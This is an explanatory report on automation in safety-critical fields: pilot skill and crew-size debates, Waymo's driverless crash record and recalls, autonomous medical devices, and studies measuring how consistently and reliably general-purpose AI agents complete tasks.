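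A later experiment suggests that pilots' thinking skills decline more than their aircraft handling. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising instrument failures.

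Air France flight 447 is the accident that best fits Bainbridge's argument. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at night, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed down and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all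 228 people aboard.

The BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Lack of practice was only part of the explanation. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the speed rose, so lowering the nose, the correct response, could bring the warning back. Other crews had lost their speed readings on the same type of aircraft and flown on safely, so the danger Bainbridge describes in such moments did not make the accident inevitable.

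The 737 MAX accidents support a different part of Bainbridge's argument, that designers also make errors and may count on the operator to make up for them. Boeing, for example, assumed that pilots would quickly counter MCAS, the program described earlier that pushed the nose down. In a 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing had tested this assumption. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor failure that caused it in both accidents. The test pilots therefore did not face the failure's other effects, which included a control column that vibrated to warn of a stall and messages that speed and altitude readings disagreed.

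The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 faced all of these in October 2018, and their manuals did not mention MCAS. According to Indonesia's final report, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The previous evening, another crew, with an off-duty pilot in the spare seat, had met the same fault in the same aircraft. They switched off the electric motor that MCAS used and completed the flight. Loss of manual skill explains little here, since the designers had relied on pilots who did not know MCAS existed.

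### One pilot or two?

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. On long flights, airlines carry three or four so some can sleep while two stay at the controls. Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to examine whether fewer pilots would be enough, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Under one proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. A flight that now needs three pilots might then need two. The other, more ambitious proposal would have a single pilot aboard for the whole flight.

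The manufacturers' case for the first proposal is reasonable. The autopilot already flies the plane in cruise, and the procedure would begin only if there were no relevant fault and no bad weather expected. A colleague asleep a few steps away is also a much better backup than none. Even Ask the Pilot's *Two Pilots, One Pilot, No Pilots* (2023), written by a sceptical airline pilot, treats the proposal as open to discussion, although it adds that the busiest moments can overwhelm two pilots whether the automation is on or off.

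Pilots' unions answer that the second pilot does much more than share the controls. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* reports the arguments from a 2025 conference in London. Two pilots check each other's understanding of what a controller has said, keep each other alert, and may notice when a colleague is ill or frozen by surprise. The article also describes Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 carrying 469 people, on which an engine exploded in 2010. Debris cut hundreds of cables, and the cockpit computers produced many messages, including advice to pump fuel into damaged tanks. The crew ignored the bad advice and landed safely. But five pilots happened to be in the cockpit that day, so the flight is better evidence for the value of human judgement than for the need for a second pilot.

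For an EASA-commissioned study of the cruise proposal, researchers at the Dutch and German aerospace centres interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. A sleeping pilot turned out to be slower to step in than the proposal suggests. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) cites earlier research in which grogginess after waking lasted up to 35 minutes. In their own simulator trials, the researchers found no effect of this grogginess on performance, but few pilots took part, and crews reported difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest. Most participants in another experiment also had difficulty following the rule that a woken pilot must wait before rejoining, which a captain is unlikely to do in an emergency, and several called a fixed recovery time unrealistic.

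In June 2025 EASA concluded that with current cockpits an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for flights with one pilot in cruise. It named five problem areas: detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks, and physiological needs such as using the toilet. The finding reflects missing evidence and does not establish that one pilot in cruise would be more dangerous. Some of the evidence was missing because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to help. Under the usual burden of proof in aviation, however, missing evidence is enough to stop the proposal. EASA wants the benefit of new cockpit technology to be proven with two pilots first.

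Fatigue matters to both sides of the debate over reduced crews. In a 2026 survey of 7,200 European airline pilots, 76.8% reported at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks, according to AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*. A pilots' association published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. Even half that share would be a serious objection to leaving one pilot alone for two hours or more. Supporters of reduced crews reply that planned sleep would leave pilots better rested. The German union Vereinigung Cockpit, in FliegerWeb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*, says nobody has shown this.

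### The Citation exemptions

Regulators already allow one pilot in some small jets, but accident records lack the comparison needed to settle the matter. In late September 2026 the FAA published a figure that resembles this comparison but doesn't provide it.

The FAA certified some older versions of the Cessna Citation for two pilots and other Citations for one. From 1984 it also granted exemptions that let specially trained pilots fly the two-pilot versions alone. It is now ending those exemptions. Its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) reviewed 18 years of accidents and found that Citations flown by one pilot under an exemption had about twice the accident rate of Citations certified for one pilot and flown by one. Both groups had a single pilot, so the figure does not measure what a second pilot adds. The summary attached to Godlewski's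 *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (2026) wrongly describes the comparison as being with two-pilot operations.

The FAA also counted accidents per aircraft, not per hour flown. If the exempted jets flew twice as many hours a year as the others, the two groups would have the same accident rate per hour. If they flew half as many, their rate would be four times that of the others. The aircraft in the two groups also differ. AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* reports that two industry groups have asked for the underlying data and a 90-day delay. In October the head of the FAA said he was open to alternatives, such as more training and modified aircraft, but the policy had not changed.

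The notice is more informative about enforcement. Of 14 exemption holders in one class of training provider, 13 lost their exemptions or were refused extensions because they had broken the conditions or failed to answer the FAA's questions. Some examiners had falsified records. Any approval for a smaller airline crew would also come with conditions on rest, training and equipment, and its safety would depend on whether airlines followed them day to day.

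### Why the pilots remain

Airlines mostly have a financial incentive to use fewer pilots. If a pilot costs $300 an hour, removing one from a 12-hour flight with 300 passengers saves $3,600, or $12 a passenger, which is worthwhile across thousands of flights. Boeing also expects airlines to need more than 600,000 new pilots over two decades, according to CNN. But an airline would first have to pay for new cockpit systems and their certification, and the remaining pilot would still need full training.

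Some legal barriers to smaller airline crews don't depend on safety evidence. AVweb's *Merlin Plans Autonomy System For Large Cargo Aircraft* reports that recent congressional report language directed the FAA not to use its funding to support smaller airline crews, a position politicians can hold whatever simulator tests show. In Europe, however, the two-pilot rule seems open to change if somebody can demonstrate equivalent safety, so the obstacle there is mainly an engineering one.

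The technical reason therefore seems the most important, and accident statistics tend to hide it. Merlin's chief executive told CNN that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents. Even if that is right, the figure leaves out flights on which a person prevented an accident. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), by Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA, cites an earlier finding that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. Most of those malfunctions are minor, and a machine could probably handle many of them. Nobody has yet shown that a machine could handle the rest, which include faults like the one on Qantas flight 32, where the automation's information was wrong.

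## Where has AI already replaced a person in safety-critical work?

Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers with nobody at the controls, which no airline yet does. The largest American service is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. In September 2026 it had more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week. The cars depend on machine-learned software to recognise objects and predict what other road users will do, and aviation regulators are still working out how to approve software of this kind.

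### How a Waymo taxi drives

Each car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Cameras read traffic lights and signs, radar measures speed and works in fog, and lidar shows the shape of objects in the dark. If low sun blinds a camera, the radar and lidar still work. The software combines their readings with a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and signals, predicts how each nearby person and vehicle will move, and chooses a path.

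Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on a scale from the engineering body SAE International. At that level, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the vehicle does all the driving within a stated operational domain. If something goes wrong, it must bring itself to a safe stop without relying on a person to take over. When the car can't interpret a scene, it may send a question to a remote assistant, who answers from an office but doesn't steer. The driving is therefore automated in the strict sense, except when the car acts on an assistant's answer.

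Waymo expanded slowly at first. Its cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, according to Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*. Waymo expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In a new city, people first drive the cars to map the streets, then specialists test the system before the public can ride. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) predicts the same sequence in Madrid, where Waymo plans to start in 2027, and in Toronto, where it plans to start in 2028.

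### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas. They were in about 183 crashes that injured someone, regardless of fault. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance, which is a reduction of 82%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 79% to 85%, if the human estimate is exact and only Waymo's count varies by chance. Waymo's cars were in three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with an expected 58, a reduction of 95%. That interval is wider, about 85% to 99%, because there were so few of these crashes.

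| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
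| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and in most of those another driver probably hit the Waymo. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, the Waymo was in front in 13 and behind in two. Better software has a limited ability to prevent other drivers from hitting the car from behind, although a car that brakes for no visible reason makes such a crash more likely.

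Waymo's own staff did this analysis, using a method they had published in peer-reviewed journals, and the company releases the data for others to check. They built the human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage for the same counties, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since busy streets have more crashes. They also raised the number of human injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

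The weighting by district matters more. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.86. Waymo's reduction looks much larger in San Francisco (90%, against 65% in Los Angeles) mostly because the human rate is so much higher there.

In an independent check, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same areas. Waymo must report even trivial contacts to the federal government, so the researchers read each incident description and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64, including doubtful cases. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers,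 with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

They found an 81% reduction in injury crashes (68% to 89%), almost the same as Waymo's figure, despite using very different inputs. Their human injury rate for San Francisco was 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark, because they covered the whole urban area and didn't correct for unreported crashes. But they also counted fewer injury crashes against Waymo, usually leaving out those where somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Such different methods rarely agree by accident, but both rely on Waymo's own mileage. The smaller study also has too little data on some groups. It found three crashes with cyclists, which is compatible with anything from a large reduction to more than three times the human rate.

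*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, using data from every company that reports to the government. This method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, but the results fit the pattern of unusually large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

One reasonable objection critics have raised to these comparisons is that an empty taxi has nobody aboard to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger, which must improve the injury figures somewhat. But airbags fire whether or not anybody is aboard, and crashes in which an airbag fired in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

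Infobae reports another objection, that Waymo's new cars are being compared with old ones, so the results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data provide evidence against this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of claims over 25.3 million miles. Compared with the latest generation of human-driven cars, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

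The objection that average drivers include drunk, tired and distracted ones is harder to answer. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. The record supports the claim that replacing average drivers with Waymo's system prevents crashes on these streets, but it doesn't show that the system drives better than a careful person.

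### What the mileage says about deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. The American rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Aviation's formula for failure-free hours, applied to miles, gave a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred test cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs data from nearly 100 deaths.

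Waymo has almost reached the smaller distance. The target would be only about 224 million miles at the 2022 rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites. But the distance has to be driven without a death, and people have died in crashes involving Waymos. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and a passing car then hit him and drove off. His death is the only one in the federal reports on Waymo from June 2025 to May 2026, according to Tucson.com's *Data*.

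Neither death suggests a fault in Waymo's driving, but a fair comparison has to include both because the human figures also count drivers who did nothing wrong. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo's count of two is lower, but it is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7. The mileage therefore can't yet show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths, and the company publishes no separate figure for deaths. At its recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need about another 43 years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

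Fewer deaths are still likely, because most fatal collisions are more violent versions of those that cause serious injuries. This inference is weakest for new kinds of failure, such as a software fault that reaches the whole fleet overnight.

### Recalls and investigations

American law doesn't require federal approval of driving software before it goes on the road. Waymo judges each release against its own safety criteria, some states require permits, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate after problems appear. The lack of required federal approval is why an operating record exists, whereas an airliner's maker must produce its safety evidence before the plane enters service. It also means that a fault may affect the public before the regulator knows about it.

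A software release on 20 August 2025 caused some Waymo cars to drive past stopped school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. Waymo had also programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the release changed how the software predicted other vehicles' intentions. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove past it because the software wrongly classified them as blocking it. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and declared a recall in December.

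The violations continued, and by late January the Austin school district had documented 23 and Atlanta's schools nine (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). In one case, on 12 January, a car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. The NTSB found that five human drivers also passed the bus. The assistant had to judge a hard case without having followed the situation, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

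*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that none of the incidents behind the recall led to a collision, and that Waymo's safety chief maintains its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. But *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations came after the repair. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

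Waymo issued two more recalls in 2026, each covering about 3,800 cars. One was for software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). The other was for software that could let a car drive at speed through closed freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). Waymo had no finished repair in either case, so it restricted when and where the cars could drive, first by tightening their weather limits and then by limiting freeway driving.

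NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a collision on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica. She reported minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. That estimate assumes the human would have been driving at the same speed before braking, so it doesn't address whether the car should have approached more cautiously at school drop-off time, which NHTSA is examining.

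### Other companies' cars

Waymo's record is weak evidence about driverless cars in general. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran a similar service in San Francisco. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise ended its driverless service that month. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough for a police report, but couldn't calculate a crash rate because Cruise hadn't published the necessary mileage.

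Tesla's robotaxis use cameras but no radar or lidar, according to Boshouwers' *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*. They began operating in Austin in June 2025. By mid-January 2026 they had been in 14 reported crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles, according to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*. The widely repeated claim that they crash four times as often as human drivers compares that rate with Tesla's own figure for an average driver, one minor crash per 229,000 miles.

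That comparison is unfair to Tesla, because robotaxi companies must report far smaller bumps than human drivers do. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Dagens gives Waymo one crash per 98,000 miles, which would make it look more than twice as dangerous as a human driver by the same comparison, but the injury data contradict this. It is fairer to compare the two companies with each other. Tesla's rate was about 1.7 times Waymo's, but with only 14 crashes, the true ratio could be between just under one and nearly three.

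Tesla's result is worse than this ratio suggests, because its cars still carried a safety monitor who could intervene. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) says that Tesla redacts much of its crash reports, so outsiders can't judge what went wrong. More recently, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, claimed that Tesla's robotaxi crashes were rising faster than the miles driven. That claim needs a better source, but no public evidence shows that Tesla has matched Waymo.

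Nobody can settle such questions while companies are allowed to keep their mileage secret. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". But in a statement quoted by Infobae, he warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. His researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, which will not be practical for much larger fleets.

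### Medical devices that decide alone

Medicine uses far more AI than road transport, but most of it advises a doctor. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed more than 1,200 devices that use AI, about three quarters of them in radiology. A typical device marks a suspected bleed on a brain scan or moves the scan to the top of the queue, and a radiologist still reads the scan. Only a few devices give results that take effect without a doctor's review.

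In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease and was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system it had authorised. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and early treatment often prevents blindness, but many patients never see an eye specialist. With IDx-DR, an assistant in an ordinary clinic photographs the retina, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year.

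Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the device, and his colleagues reported its main trial in npj Digital Medicine in 2018. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites and could analyse 819. For comparison, an independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the software's results. The device detected the disease in 87.2% of people who had it (sensitivity; 95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (specificity; 88.3% to 92.7%). Both results exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had agreed with the FDA beforehand.

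If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the device would catch 87 of them, miss 13, and send 84 healthy people to a specialist. Such error rates would make an aircraft system useless, but they do less harm here. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, and next year's test may still catch a missed case in time because the disease usually develops slowly. For patients who would otherwise not be tested, catching 87 of 100 cases is a large improvement.

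Automated reading of chest X-rays uses a more cautious design. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 to report X-rays by itself when it is highly confident that they are normal, leaving the rest to a radiologist. In a 2023 study in Radiology, Louis Plesner and colleagues ran it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. ChestLink flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images and missed only one of 617 with critical findings, but it cleared just 120 of the 429 normal images. It could have handled 7.8% of the workload, which would help a busy department but is far from replacing a radiologist. The study was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the result.

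In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. It covers about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions and excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software may act alone, and it is supposed to pass doubtful cases to a doctor. Even if all 250 renewals were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. That rate may be acceptable for a cholesterol tablet but not for a drug where a wrong dose can kill.

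Doctronic supported its case with 500 urgent-care consultations in which its system's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. Renewing a prescription is a different task, where the main danger is that the patient's health has changed since the last prescription. The software can detect such a change only if someone reports it or it appears in the records.

### What happened to radiologists

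Demand for radiologists has risen since 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them because AI would read images better than they do within five years, or perhaps ten. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology had offered a record 1,208 places that year, that vacancy rates were also at record levels, and that radiologists' average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

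Hinton was partly right about the images, since some programs match or beat radiologists at particular findings. But each program covers a small part of what a radiologist looks for, and may do worse on images from another hospital's scanner. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, talking to patients and other doctors, and teaching. Hospitals have been ordering more scans, so faster reading can increase the amount of work without reducing the number of radiologists. Demand for radiologists could still fall later, especially if one system learns to read most kinds of scan and regulators let it report alone.

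### What the successes share

Waymo's cars and the two imaging devices all work in narrow domains, but the domains are narrow in different ways. The cars handle an enormous variety of situations, but only on streets Waymo has mapped and in weather it accepts. IDx-DR checks one kind of photograph for one condition. In each case, someone can state the limits on what the system is allowed to do and change them when a fault appears, as Waymo did after the floods.

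They also have a safe fallback for uncertain cases. A taxi can stop, and an imaging system can leave the decision to a specialist. An airliner over the Atlantic has no such fallback, which probably explains more of the difference between taxis and aircraft than any gap in software quality. Even a good fallback needs testing as carefully as normal operation. Cruise's car injured the pedestrian further by pulling over. Stopping is also much less safe when the same cause stops many cars at once than when it stops one. In December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic.

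Outcomes also have to be measurable and reasonably frequent. At the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter would have nearly 190 injury crashes per quarter, so a real improvement shows up within months. In eye screening, the AI's results can be compared directly with those of expert graders. Prescription renewals are harder to assess because harm from a wrong renewal may appear months later and have several possible causes.

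Gradual expansion lets a company learn from a small deployment before a fault can affect many people, but it works only if each step produces evidence about the next. Waymo's years on city streets provided little evidence about how its cars would handle closed freeway construction zones, and the company discovered that problem after it had put passengers on freeways.

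## How reliable are general-purpose AI agents by engineering standards?

Waymo can specify which streets its cars may use and in what weather. General-purpose AI agents have no comparable operational domain, so their testers use other measures. Some measure how much an agent's results vary when nothing important about the task changes. Others measure how long a task can get before the agent usually fails.

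### Four dimensions from older industries

Rabanser and colleagues turned each of the four dimensions they took from engineering into tests that measure how much an agent's results change.

| Dimension | Example from engineering | Test for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Flight-critical software must run deterministically | Repeat each task five times under the same conditions |
| Robustness | Manufacturers test aircraft sensors in extreme temperatures and turbulence | Reword the request, change data formats, make tools fail |
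| Predictability | Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is, from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | Aviation regulators set lower probability limits for more harmful failures | Have a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm |

The car industry also recognises that a system can fail even when every part works as designed, for instance because a sensor has limited accuracy in some conditions. Many agent failures are of this kind. For example, an agent might book the wrong day because a traveller wrote "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning".

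To measure outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and record the share of successes, p. The score is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1 on it. So does an agent that always fails, because its results are just as repeatable. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. At a success rate of p = 0.8, the score is only (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, because the formula compares the variance of the results, p(1 − p) = 0.16, with the largest possible variance, 0.25. The results have 64% of the maximum variance, and the score is the remaining 36%.

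With only five runs per task, the measured consistency score tends to be too high. An agent with a true 80% chance of success would score 0.49 on average, because about a third of the time all five runs succeed and it looks perfectly consistent. The ICML 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in this calculation that readers found in a preprint, so consistency figures quoted from the preprint may be wrong.

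The same agent can look excellent or poor depending on what counts as success. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task will succeed at least once in five tries 99.97% of the time (1 − 0.2⁵), but all five times only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The higher figure matters to someone who wants one good proof and can check it, while the lower one matters to an airline whose agent handles five identical refund requests.

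### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after they removed flawed ones. Where they could, they switched off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words. Results still varied between runs, partly because of rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are.

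Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench, where the agent has a limited set of possible actions, and barely visible on GAIA.

Consistency remained low even for the newest models. Agents tended to use the same types of action on each attempt but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

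Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved clearly, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence scores can't be used to identify the 30% that failed. That requires higher confidence on tasks that succeed than on tasks that fail. On GAIA, the models' ability to separate the two did not improve noticeably, and it was worse in some recent models. On τ-bench it improved somewhat, but for most models, keeping only the most confident results was still no better than keeping a random selection.

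Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Almost all the models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but some did much worse when the request was reworded. The result for failing tools is weaker than it looks because few faults reached the agents. According to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, a fault struck 20% of calls, but the test software retried those calls up to three times, so the agent saw a fault in only about 2% of calls.

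Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, are a narrow basis for general conclusions. They also relied on a language model to judge safety, and they switched off the randomness, which may have made agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The sample is also far too small to measure the failure rates that engineers care about. Even if a model had succeeded in all 955 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 320, at 95% confidence. That figure is optimistic because the five runs of each task are not independent.

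In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They accept it only for a system that never fails, and they expect agents to stay far from that point because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

This part of the reply is weak, because an employer doesn't make a job harder whenever agents improve. On a fixed task, raising the success rate from 80% to 99% also raises outcome consistency from 0.36 to 0.96, so greater capability brings some reliability. The reply is stronger on robustness and harm. A model can score 99% on a benchmark and still fail when requests are reworded, and the score doesn't show whether the remaining 1% of failures are harmless or serious, such as deleting a database.

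### Do newer models do better?

The newest models in that study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) tested later models on 100 programming tasks, five times each. Engineers from Toptal, the freelance network where Vrdoljak and colleagues work, wrote the tasks and a grading program for each. Full credit requires meeting every criterion.

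| Model | Average score, with partial credit | Tasks solved fully at least once in five runs | Tasks solved fully in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 25 | 1 |

Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that current models find hard, so the low totals don't describe everyday programming. For judging reliability, the gap between the last two columns matters more. Opus 5.5 could solve more tasks than Astra, but Astra was better at solving the same task every time. If each Opus 5.5 run had an independent 26.6% chance of full credit on every task, the model would have solved about 79 tasks at least once and almost none all five times. Its actual results fall between that and perfect repeatability.

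These figures probably make the agents look slightly more reliable than they are, because Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated runs that reached a limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5. A customer would count those runs as failures.

Other tests from autumn 2026 also found large differences between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when testers repeated 50 tasks, the result changed on 18% of them for the model it calls GPT-Sol and on 46% for the one it calls Sonnet. The average scores barely changed because about as many tasks went from failure to success as from success to failure.

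*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,640 runs of agents built on three sizes of the open Qwen3.5 model, across four scientific tasks. Among serious attempts, about 54% of the variation in scores came from repeating the same set-up and the rest from changing it, so a single run is a poor way to compare two agents.

A harsher robustness test produced much larger losses than Rabanser and colleagues had found. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares tasks in a clean environment with the same tasks with hazards added. The five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the clean tasks but first on the hazardous ones, so the clean-task ranking poorly predicted which agent would handle hazards best. None of these studies repeats the original tests on newer models,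 so they show that inconsistency persists but not how much it has changed.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time, and defines the 80% horizon in the same way. Task length here means human working time, so a four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people four hours, however long the agent takes.

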